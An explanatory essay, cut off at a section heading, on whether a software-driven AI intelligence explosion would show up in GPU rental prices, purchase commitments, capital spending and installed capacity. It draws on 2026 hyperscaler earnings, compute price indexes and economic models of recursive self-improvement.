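# Would a software-driven intelligence explosion show up in hardware and capital spending?

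## What a software intelligence explosion is, and what spending figures record

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from better algorithms alone. AI systems take over the search for better algorithms, those algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and progress speeds up without more chips or human researchers. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about whether this could happen and what an outsider would see if it did.

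That second disagreement matters in practice because outsiders mostly count physical and financial things, such as chips, data centers, orders and quarterly spending. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that most policy proposals for AI also rely on hardware, for example by tracking where chips go, and that rapid software progress would soon make such measures outdated for the leading developers. Spending differs from a chip count because people decide how much to spend, and they might react to a takeoff (a period in which AI progress accelerates sharply because AI does AI research) even if the takeoff did not need their money.

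### The loop, and the loops it differs from

AI developers make progress by using more compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, or by improving the software. Software here covers the structure of a neural network, the training procedure, the choice of data, and the "scaffolding" of ordinary code that lets a finished model use tools or work through a long task. Some software improvements give the same result for less compute, and others give results that no earlier system produced. These categories overlap, because a developer who needs half the compute for a given model can use the rest to train a better one.

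Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the first kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One simple measure is the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, which algorithmic progress cut by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, efficiency doubled roughly every nine months, mostly through the work of human researchers.

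When AI does this research, it creates a feedback loop. Higher efficiency makes the next model more capable on the same chips, the more capable model finds further improvements faster, and those improvements raise efficiency again. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration if the growth rate of efficiency rises with its level while human labor and compute stay fixed. Steady doubling would not qualify, however fast, because its growth rate is constant. Whether the loop is strong enough depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find and whether a scarce input limits the research.

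Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the mathematical case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, while Forethought uses it for very rapid, accelerating progress that ends in significantly superhuman AI. The infinite case doesn't matter for a question about spending, because governments and investors would still want to know about a self-sustaining acceleration that ended after a year or two.

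Other feedback loops depend on new hardware. AI could help engineers design better chips, which would train better AI. It could also help factories make chips faster or more cheaply, so that developers had more of them. In a third loop, capable AI raises output and revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. Each loop takes time in the physical world and requires someone to buy new hardware before it can repeat, so an outsider who tracks orders would almost necessarily see some sign of it. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often have these loops in mind when they object that factories cannot keep pace. That objection does not apply to the software loop, which does not depend on new hardware. For the same reason, the software loop could in principle run without appearing in hardware orders.

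Modellers hold compute fixed to test whether software alone would be enough for an intelligence explosion, not to forecast that laboratories will stop buying chips. Forethought states that hardware probably would not stay constant once AI could do all of AI research, and that this makes an explosion more likely than its own analysis implies. Cunningham and colleagues also start with fixed compute, then add a feedback loop in which higher output finances more compute. A software intelligence explosion is therefore compatible with record chip purchases, so heavy buying is not evidence against one. Nor is the definition alone enough to determine what would happen to spending.

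### What the chips are for

A frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable AI models, uses compute for three purposes. Training compute goes into the large final run that produces a model. Researchers use experimental compute to test whether a new idea works before they try it in a full run. Inference compute runs finished models, which may serve paying customers or the lab's own automated researchers.

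In Cunningham and colleagues' model, three kinds of compute enter the loop at different places. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency determine how capable an AI model becomes. Experimental compute and inference compute help turn that capability into new algorithms. For example, a lab with ten thousand AI systems working as researchers needs inference compute to run them and experimental compute to run the trials they propose. A shortage of any of the three could slow the loop.

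Spending figures, however, give information about the total stock of compute but very little about how it is used. Much of the same hardware can switch between serving customers and running experiments, and its invoice is the same either way. Cunningham and colleagues list the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference for research as one of the biggest unknowns in the field, and ask AI companies to publish it.

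### The indicators

Money for AI hardware leaves traces at several stages, from the first scramble for capacity to the day when machines run.

Prices react soonest. They include the purchase price of a chip and its hourly rental price, either under a contract or on the spot market, where capacity is rented at short notice. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) cited spot-market prices as a sign that demand exceeded supply. A high price indicates scarcity but not its cause, which can be a late delivery of chips or a surge of research.

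Orders and purchase commitments are binding promises to buy or lease later, and they can be much larger than current spending. According to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), Google's parent Alphabet had purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Together these are more than five times what Alphabet plans to invest in all of 2026. Companies that sell computing report such promises from their customers as a backlog, which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion on the same date, and ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026) gives $561 billion for Google's cloud division.

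Companies also issue guidance, a forecast to investors of what they will spend in the coming quarter or year. Guidance is the closest thing to a public statement of intent, but actual spending can differ from it for ordinary reasons. Microsoft expected capital spending of more than $50 billion for July to September 2026 but reported $45.2 billion because suppliers from whom it rents capacity delivered late, according to its *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

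Capital spending, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. A company counts the full cost as capex when it acquires the asset, but spreads that cost over years of use when calculating profit. This is why Alphabet could report a profit of $26.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026 while spending more cash than it took in. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) puts its free cash flow, the cash from operations less capital spending, at minus $9.07 billion.

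Three features of the capex figure can mislead someone who reads it as a count of computing power:

- It mixes different assets. Roughly three quarters of Microsoft's $45.2 billion went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors of both the AI and the general-purpose kind, and the rest on longer-lived assets.
- It mixes price with quantity. Microsoft attributed part of its spending in both the June and the September quarters to dearer components, memory among them, so some of the rise bought no additional computing.
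- It depends on how accountants class a lease. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capex on the day the lease starts, and leaves operating leases out altogether.

In July 2026, Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. One test for a finance lease is whether it runs for most of the asset's life, so a longer assumed life moves future leases into the operating class and out of capex. Microsoft therefore lowered its 2026 capex forecast to about $175 billion, which would have looked like a cut in investment to an outsider who saw only that number. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told investors that apart from this effect the company's investment expectations were unchanged.

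The last indicator, installed capacity, is the closest of these to a direct measure of computing power. Companies usually state it as electrical power. Microsoft added about a gigawatt in the quarter to June 2026, and UDN reports that Oracle, another large cloud company, plans to add 7 gigawatts over the next few years and to exceed 10 in total by the end of its 2028 financial year. Electrical power is only a proxy for computing, since newer chips do more work per watt, and it doesn't capture gains from better software. In the September quarter Microsoft raised the throughput of the systems behind its Copilot assistant by more than 50 percent, and it sold some of the capacity that such efficiency work had freed. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, beat expectations in the same quarter that capex fell short. This was ordinary engineering, not a takeoff, but it is a small, documented example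 of better software raising useful output without a matching rise in spending.

### Landlords and tenants

Some frontier labs own much of their compute, and others rent it. The difference decides whose books an outsider has to read.

Suppose a cloud provider buys chips for $10 billion to meet a lab's demand for compute, then rents them to the lab for five years at $3 billion a year. The provider reports $10 billion of capital spending when it acquires the chips. The lab reports no capital spending and records the $3 billion a year as an operating cost, alongside salaries and electricity. If the lab is a private company, it may not have to publish even that.

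The most important companies renting computing power to AI labs are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their reports give outsiders only patchy information about individual labs. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft's commercial backlog had grown by 84 percent in a year, or by 25 percent without OpenAI, and the difference between the two rates reflects the size of OpenAI's commitments. Nearly 90 percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the financial year came from customers other than frontier model developers. The labs may well account for a larger share of recent investment than of revenue, but Microsoft's public figures still combine any change in their demand with a much larger volume of other business.

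Spending figures are not much clearer when a company owns the chips. Alphabet has its own frontier lab, Google DeepMind, and also rents computing to others. When it issued its first forecast for 2026, its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said most of the spending would go to AI compute for DeepMind and to meeting demand from cloud customers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A single figure therefore covers both the lab's own research and computing for customers, some of whom compete with the lab. Alphabet also reported a narrower figure, a third-quarter operating loss of $7.66 billion on what it calls "Alphabet-level activities", which it said mainly reflected AI research and development. But that is an expense line that combines several items and does not show the amount of compute.

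Hyperscalers also rent computing capacity from other companies. Ashkenazi warned in October that this would squeeze Alphabet's profit margins in the near term, since rent that is not booked as capex shows up in margins instead. Microsoft rents from smaller specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期* (2026) puts one of Microsoft's contracts with Nebius at nearly $20 billion. If such a deal counts as a finance lease, Microsoft books it as capital spending, and the specialist may already have booked the purchase of the same chips. Industry-wide capex totals may therefore count some machines twice, while totals for only the largest companies will miss others.

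### The scale of spending in 2025, 2026 and 2027

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital assets in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). After the first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026.

LaC News24 (2026) lists newer plans of about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. The Microsoft figure is its July forecast, which the company lowered to about $170 billion on 28 October because of the late deliveries. With that change, the four plans total roughly $740 billion, or 80 percent more than in 2025.

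The $170 billion appears to cover calendar year 2026, though press accounts disagree. In Microsoft's transcript, Hood gives the figure for "the calendar year" directly after her forecast for the last quarter of 2026, and ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026) also assigns it to 2026. UDN's report on the shortfall assigns it to the financial year ending in June 2027 in one paragraph and to calendar year 2027 in another. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* puts Microsoft's spending for the first nine months of 2026 at $118.1 billion. Adding the little over $50 billion that Hood forecast for the final quarter gives a total of about $170 billion.

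In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion, up from roughly $24 billion a year earlier according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Microsoft's rose from $34.9 billion to $45.2 billion. Both figures fell short of analysts' expectations, so an outsider could accurately have reported that quarter's AI spending as either a surge or a disappointment.

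There are fewer firm numbers for 2027 than the coverage suggests. Ashkenazi said that Alphabet's capital spending would increase significantly and that details would follow with the fourth-quarter results. UDN and ServerNews both report a figure above $300 billion, but ServerNews notes that the company gave no figure, and UDN's quotation from Ashkenazi doesn't include one. The $300 billion is best read as a number circulating among investors and reporters. Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Oracle expects its own to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and decline in 2029. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, some $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. The estimate may cover more companies than the usual four, so it can't be converted directly into a growth rate,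 but it implies another very large increase either way.

### The question

Capital spending is already rising fast, so a signal of a software intelligence explosion would have to be a departure from the path that company guidance and analysts' forecasts had set out beforehand. If spending passes a trillion dollars in 2027, for example, that would roughly match a large bank's existing forecast, which assumes no takeoff.

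Planned capital spending changes considerably for ordinary business reasons. Alphabet's forecast for 2026 rose from $175–185 billion in February to $195–205 billion by the summer, an increase of about 11 percent at the midpoint. Microsoft's forecast changed once because of an accounting rule and once because suppliers were late. Nobody could reasonably attribute a change in spending to a takeoff unless the change was larger than such revisions or followed a pattern they could not produce. A takeoff might even reduce spending, if labs found that they could do more with the chips they had.

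The timing of any signal also matters. Forethought thinks AI systems able to do all of AI development might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, on fixed computing power, whereas companies report capital spending quarterly and after the fact. If a change became visible only once the acceleration was over, it would be too late for regulators, rivals and investors to respond. So the question is whether a takeoff would cause chip prices, orders and purchase commitments, guidance, capital spending or installed capacity to depart from the expected path early enough for someone outside the labs to act on it.

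## The case that compute prices and spending would jump

The simplest argument for a visible takeoff is that better software makes chips more valuable. A better model does more valuable work on the same chip, which raises the value of every chip that can run it, including those already installed. Factories can't add many chips within a few months, so labs and their customers would bid up the price of existing ones. High prices and growing revenue would then pay for new orders. On this view, even a takeoff that needed no new hardware would raise rental prices first, then purchase commitments, and finally capital spending.

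### Why better models would make chips dearer

Suppose a new algorithm lets a chip that used to draft emails maintain a company's software. Customers would pay more for an hour of that chip, although the hardware hasn't changed.

Chips normally lose value as they age because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), demand for Nvidia's H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) held firm in late 2025, although most observers had expected it to lose value once the company's newer Blackwell chips arrived. By early 2026, some customers were renewing contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier. We would expect this if better AI models made old hardware more valuable, but any severe shortage would have the same effect.

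Buyers who want more chips have to wait. SemiAnalysis found that in spring 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Supply is also limited over the longer term. In a July 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that a lab's compute grows about threefold a year, and split that growth into three factors: 1.4 from better chips, 1.2 from new factories, and 1.8 from AI taking production away from other devices. He expects a shortage of lithography machines to hold back new factories until at least 2030. He also expects AI to take 86 percent of one of the most advanced manufacturing processes by the end of 2027, up from 60 percent, which would leave little room for its share to keep growing. If that share stopped growing, the other two factors would increase a lab's compute only about 1.7-fold a year.

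A takeoff lasting a few months would therefore end before chip supply could grow much, so the extra demand for chips would mostly raise their price.

Higher rents also encourage new purchases. Neoclouds, specialist firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, order more hardware when prices rise, and SemiAnalysis points out that these orders tighten supply further. Higher rents also let old chips earn money for longer, which improves the expected return on new ones. A neocloud with a five-year contract from a large customer can borrow against it to pay for the hardware.

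Patel notes that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year while lab compute grows threefold. Revenue can grow faster than compute if a lab earns a higher margin, pays and charges more for compute, or gives more of its compute to paying customers. Patel believes all three have been happening. If Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold again, to about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, higher margins alone could explain the growth only if they reached the mid-90s in percent, which he finds implausible. If the trend continues, which he stresses it may not, he expects compute to become much more expensive.

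However, a price rise doesn't always lead to more buying. In early 2026, the cost of memory rose so fast that server makers raised their own prices further, and some operators delayed or abandoned new deployments. An outsider would need to know whether the rise was in rents, which makes a new chip a better investment, or in component costs, which makes it a worse one.

### What an H100 that replaced an engineer would be worth

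In his essay, Patel calculates how high compute prices could go. He argues that if one H100, or equivalent hardware, could run a true human-level software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current rates for engineers. He puts that at 15 times the spot price.

Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, $250,000 is $28.54 an hour. Dividing that by Patel's multiple of 15 gives a spot price of about $1.90, which was low for an H100 by the summer of 2026. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) gives a price of about $2.75 an hour for August, derived from bets on the prediction market Kalshi. At that price, an H100 costs $24,090 a year and Patel's multiple falls to about 10.4.

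The result depends much more on how many chips it takes to replace an engineer. If the model needed eight H100s to do one engineer's work, each would be worth an eighth as much. If one H100 could work at human speed around the clock, it would work more than four times the roughly 2,000 hours a person works in a year. But the estimate can be far off and still imply a visible change. If Patel's $250,000 were five times too high, the chip would still be worth about twice its August rent.

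### Why rents might stay below that value

One reader commented that Patel's essay "conflates value with price". The $250,000 is the value of the work, while the rent depends on how chip owners, chipmakers, labs and customers divide the gain. The reader expected competition among labs to push the rent down towards the cost of the next-best alternative.

Patel himself raises a different problem, which is that ten million extra software engineers might lower the value of each one, so an H100 might never earn the full $250,000. He isn't convinced, because economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, but he concedes that AI workers might arrive in too large a number and too quickly for the comparison to hold. Readers replied that immigrants are also consumers, which AI workers are not, and that people take years to move into new specialties, while a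 lab can copy an AI worker at once. The readers probably have the better argument over a period of months, because an engineer's current salary reflects a limited supply of engineers and would be a poor guide to the value of the ten-millionth copy.

Whether rents would approach the value of the work depends on how much valuable work there is compared with the number of chips. Suppose a market has 1,000 identical chips and enough engineering work, worth $28 an hour, to occupy 400 of them. The other 600 do work worth perhaps $3 an hour. Nobody will pay $28 for a chip when an identical one is available for $3, so every chip rents for about $3 and the users with the best work keep the difference. If there is instead enough $28 work for 1,200 chips, users will bid almost $28 to avoid going without, and every chip will rent for nearly that much.

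So the price depends on the value of the least valuable job that still gets a chip. For Patel's prediction to come true, AI systems would need enough highly paid work to occupy nearly all suitable chips, even after the pay for that work had fallen. Better software makes this harder in one respect, because each chip does more work, so demand would have to grow at least as fast. But if automated researchers need chips for experiments, labs might want almost unlimited compute for research.

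Compute prices would also depend on how many labs are bidding. A single lab with a much better model only has to outbid people with less valuable uses, so it can keep most of the gain. If several labs have similar models, they bid against each other for the same chips. This competition reduces the labs' profits, as the reader argued, but while chips are scarce, much of that money goes to chip owners as higher rent. The same reader accepted that these higher rents could last until the supply of machines, memory or power expanded.

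As the price of GPU time rose, people would stop buying it for less valuable uses. Patel expects that at $20 an hour nobody would use GPUs to make trivial short videos. Another reader disagreed, because the compute needed for a task of fixed difficulty keeps falling and might fall faster than chip prices rise. If outsiders saw low-value services still expanding during a supposed takeoff, they could infer that highly valuable work was probably not taking all the chips.

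Some evidence suggests that chip owners don't capture most of the gains. In a separate analysis of who profits from AI, SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips running frontier workloads produce 30 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. Yet in August a B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for only a little over twice as much as an H100, a Hopper chip. Tokens are an imperfect measure of value, and the 30-fold gain combines new hardware with new software, but chip rents clearly did not rise in proportion to output. Model developers earned higher margins, and the price of memory rose sixfold in a year.

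Patel also acknowledges that predictions of scarcity have a poor record. The biologist Paul Ehrlich lost a bet that a basket of commodities would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990, because producers and users found ways around the shortages. Patel thinks chip supply is much less flexible, and expects compute to become cheap again only once robots can build computers from raw materials. Even if he is wrong about the next decade, an outsider would notice a price spike that lasted several months.

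### The feedback loops that run through money

Rising spending could also speed up the takeoff through a feedback loop in which AI raises output and output pays for more compute. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the money also buys data. "Output" can mean a country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue.

They express the strength of each step as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one percent. In the condition below, ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of output (Y) to AI capabilities (C). A is algorithmic efficiency and Ȧ is the rate at which researchers improve it. T stands for training compute, D for data, E for experimental compute, and K for the inference compute that runs automated researchers. Acceleration sustains itself if:

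```
  ε(Ȧ,C) · ε(C,A) / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]                          software loop
+ ε(Y,C) · [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]                              money for training and data
+ ε(C,A) · ε(Y,C) · [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ,A)]      money for research compute
> 1
```

The top line is the software loop alone. The denominator adjusts for how past discoveries affect the difficulty of the next one. In the middle line, capable AI earns money that pays for training compute and data, which improve the next model directly. In the last line, the money pays for experiments and automated researchers, which improve the algorithms, and those in turn improve the next model.

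Both lines that involve money contain ε(Y,C), so they are zero if more capable AI earns no extra money. This could happen if AI became much better at finding algorithms without becoming more useful to customers.

Cunningham and colleagues have roughly calibrated only the software loop, not the whole condition. The software loop would sustain itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI test results, raised research productivity by 15 percent. They estimate 9 percent, relying partly on engineers' self-reported productivity, which they consider too optimistic. The software loop therefore has about 0.6 of the strength it needs to sustain itself, and the money loops would have to supply the other 0.4.

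If labs needed more chips to sustain the acceleration, it would show up in orders. But it would not be a software intelligence explosion, which requires the strength of the software feedback loop to exceed 1 without more hardware. With a loop that strong, labs would not need more chips, though the value of a chip would still give them good reason to buy some.

The condition also assumes that compute grows one for one with output, which is reasonable over several years but conflicts with the claim that chip supply is almost fixed for months. One lab can get more chips by outbidding another, but if all the labs bid at once, they mostly pay more for the same chips. Spending would then jump without much increase in compute, and the money loops would do little to speed up AI until factories could produce more chips. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect the larger economic loops to be slower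 than the software loop.

Evidence on ε(Y,C) depends on whether "output" means that of the whole economy or of individual AI firms. For the whole economy, the effect still seems small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. For individual AI firms, they regard it as self-evident that revenue from better models already pays for more chips. They also note that lab budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. Spending could therefore be an earlier signal of a takeoff, because investors who learned of one could fund new orders before customers had paid for anything. But spending can also jump because investors are excited about something that never happens.

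### What happened to rental prices in 2026

GPU rental prices rose sharply in 2026, although estimates of the increase differ. In SemiAnalysis's monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm focuses on contracts because most rentals last at least six months. Posted prices for on-demand capacity often stay the same for long periods while the capacity sells out.

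Ornn, a start-up that also brokers GPU capacity, publishes an index with much larger swings. The venture investor Tunguz reports that its price for a B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. In May, according to Semafor, Ornn's H100 price was up 63 percent in a month. Part of the rise was a recovery, since *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that H100 and B200 rents fell about 23 percent in the first quarter.

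A third company, Silicon Data, combines prices from about 100 sources. 世界新聞網's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) gives its figures for January and early August.

| Measure | Chip | Earlier price per hour | Later price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
| Kalshi bets | H100 | about $1.70 (March 2026) | about $2.75 (August 2026) |
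| Silicon Data | H100 | just under $2 (January 2026) | nearly $3 (August 2026) |
| Silicon Data | B200 | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50–5.80 (August 2026) |
| Ornn | B200 | $2.31 (early March 2026) | $6.17 (17 August 2026) |

Someone checking B200 prices for signs of a takeoff could have found either a surge or a modest rise over the same months, depending on the index. If $2.31 was close to Ornn's low point, Ornn's January price was about $3. By August, Ornn's price had roughly doubled, while Silicon Data's had risen only 10 to 20 percent from a much higher starting point.

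Armani reports that Ornn's price index for the B200 fell 13 percent between 20 July and 17 August, while the price of the H200, an improved Hopper chip, ended the period where it started.

The decline did not last, and by late October rents had risen 160 percent since January for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Ornn figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. In China, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reported no change in any of its 19 indexes on 12 October, although one buyer in Beijing had raised an offer slightly.

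There is less evidence for November. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* showed an H100 price of $2.82 in mid-November, the same as in January. The other prices on that page stopped in April or earlier, so this one may also have been out of date.

None of these indexes covers the largest deals well. Semafor notes that Ornn and Silicon Data rely on spot prices from smaller clouds because they can't see the contracts of companies such as Google and Meta. Patel cites reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about $11.20 per GPU-hour, roughly twice the spot price. Labs need large, secure clusters, so their costs could rise considerably before a spot index showed the increase.

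The SemiAnalysis composite also excludes any price that jumps implausibly far in one step and blends in new survey results gradually. Both are sensible ways to prevent errors, but they would delay or hide the first signs of a real jump.

### How much of the rise had ordinary causes

SemiAnalysis can explain the rise up to March without a takeoff. Coding agents, which write and test software over many steps, were using far more compute, as were services that generate images and video. Newly funded AI companies wanted their own GPUs, and more businesses were running openly available models. On the supply side, contract prices for some types of memory were heading for four or five times their level a year earlier. This raised server prices, which kept some new capacity off the market.

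No published figures divide the rise among these causes. According to the Russian report on Ornn's data, the data don't identify why demand jumped or account for limits on hardware, data centers and electricity. So ordinary causes could, in principle, explain the whole rise. Coding agents are the hardest to classify, because labs both sell them and use them for AI research. A rise in their use could be ordinary commercial growth, the beginning of automated research, or both.

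Tunguz offers some evidence that better models raise chip prices. He found that every major model release since September 2025 came just before or alongside a jump in the B200's price. This fits the argument that smarter software makes a chip more valuable. But developers released major models so often in this period that many price jumps would have fallen near a release by chance.

To signal an intelligence explosion, compute prices would have to rise more than they did in 2026. Ornn's H100 price rose 63 percent in one month, and its H200 price more than doubled in ten months, in a year when Cunningham and colleagues thought self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun. A tenfold rise of the kind Patel describes would stand out clearly, but a real takeoff might only double prices if labs and customers kept most of the gains, and a doubling would not stand out.

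Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia's shares fell 7.6 percent in October as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure and the debts of neoclouds, even though GPU rents were rising. This weakens the link between high rents and new orders, because a neocloud that depends on borrowing may be unable to expand if lenders have lost confidence, however much its existing chips earn.

### Futures as a forecast of compute prices

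Compute rental prices reflect current scarcity. A futures contract sets a price now for compute delivered later, so it could show what traders expect. If many traders expected a takeoff, contracts for next year would become more expensive even while current rents stayed the same.

Compute futures can reflect an expected price rise more fully than gold futures can, because nobody can store an hour of computing. A trader who expects gold to become more expensive can buy it now and store it, which keeps the futures price close to today's price. Without that option, the price of a compute future can move much further from the current rent.

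CME Group (2026), which runs several large American futures exchanges, announced two such contracts in August. Each would represent a month's rent for one H100 or B200, based on Silicon Data's indexes, and the company said they would give insight into future AI spending. It planned to start trading on 5 October, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, had not finished its review. Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026) lists the regulator's questions, including whether compute prices are reliable and whether traders could manipulate them. In December, *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), a company announcement, gave 8 January 2027 as the end of the review period and said professional traders could trade compute futures on a regulated European market.

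The regulator's doubts apply equally to using these prices as a warning. Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market* describes a fragmented trade in which informal brokers offer capacity through WhatsApp and Telegram. Chips, locations and contract lengths all differ. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch* adds that GPUs, unlike metals, lose value quickly when new models arrive. The price of an H100 contract might therefore fall during a takeoff if the new AI systems needed newer chips.

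Prediction markets already provide a rough forecast of compute prices. On 17 August, when the B200 rented for $6.17 on Ornn's index, Polymarket traders gave it a 65 percent chance of ending the year below $6 and only a 5 percent chance of ending below $3.50. They expected prices neither to collapse nor to take off. However, Armani considers these markets too small for large companies to hedge their compute costs, and a small market gives informed traders little reason to take part.

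Long-term lease prices also reflect what owners expect future rents to be. An owner who expected rents to multiply would want a high price for committing a chip for five years. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported an offer in October of 84,000 yuan per server per month for five years, compared with 87,000 yuan for a one-year lease elsewhere in China. The five-year deal was still under negotiation, and owners often accept less in return for a guaranteed tenant, but the offer gives no sign that this owner expected compute to become many times more valuable.

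The most useful traders would be the labs and the largest cloud companies. A lab that saw its own research accelerating would have good reason to buy compute futures, and its purchases would raise the price before it announced anything. But the largest companies may prefer not to trade. Semafor cites Don Wilson, founder of the trading firm DRW, who argues that companies such as Google and Meta benefit from keeping prices opaque. If the labs and cloud companies stayed out, the futures price would mostly reflect outsiders' guesses about the labs.

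## The case that AI could accelerate on the chips already installed

If the software loop were strong enough, a lab could improve its AI faster each month on the hardware it already has, while its spending followed the plan it had already announced. An outsider who watched only orders and capex would then see nothing unusual. The argument from scarcity assumes instead that a takeoff would lead labs to seek more chips.

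Each discovery makes the next one easier by reducing the computing power that automated research needs, but also harder by using up an easy idea. Progress can accelerate without a matching rise in spending only if the first effect outweighs the second for long enough to matter.

### When one discovery pays for the next

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this case in a 2025 Forethought report. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model in early 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies afterwards. Eth and Davidson expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. The copies might be slow researchers at first. If each copy took thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software would then shorten that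 time.

To show when such a workforce would keep speeding up, they imagine a lab with a single AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the system's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. Suppose each further doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two copies write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four copies write the 4.5 papers after that in little more than a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, so mathematically efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If the second doubling instead takes six papers and the third takes 18, the first three doublings take two, three and four and a half months, and progress slows down.

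These cases differ in r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example that speeds up, r is about 1.7, and in the one that fizzles it is about 0.6. When r is above 1, each round of progress adds more research capacity than the next round requires. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

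### Ten doublings with no new chips

To see how long this might take, we need an equation for the speed of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard one from the economics of innovation. If AI does all the research, it becomes:

```
Ȧ = δ · (A · Z)^λ · A^(1−β)

With Z fixed:   Ȧ/A is proportional to A^(λ−β),   and   r = λ/β
```

A is software efficiency, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, Z is the stock of chips and δ is a constant. The product A · Z is therefore the amount of automated research the lab can do. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make discoveries only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

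With chips fixed, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses four months for the first doubling, purely as an illustration.

| λ | β | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 13.9 months | 81 months |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.6 months | 19 months |

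When r is 2, efficiency rises about 16-fold in the first year and a further 65-fold in the next seven months. Patel estimates that a lab's compute triples each year, which would give it only 5.5 times as many chips over the same 19 months. A lab could therefore add no chips and still become far more capable.

The acceleration is much weaker if r is just above 1. At an r of 1.2, the lab reaches the thousandfold gain ten months sooner than it would with steady doubling, and even people inside the lab would find the acceleration hard to notice in the first year.

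Progress can also be fast for a while without more spending when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year on fixed hardware. They say this is very roughly comparable to the recent yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. So a year of fast progress without new chips would not prove that a software intelligence explosion had begun.

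None of these paths can continue forever, because there must be some limit to what a fixed number of chips can do, and r would fall to zero as software approached that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability, since humans are only the first species clever enough to do science.

### Whether r is above 1

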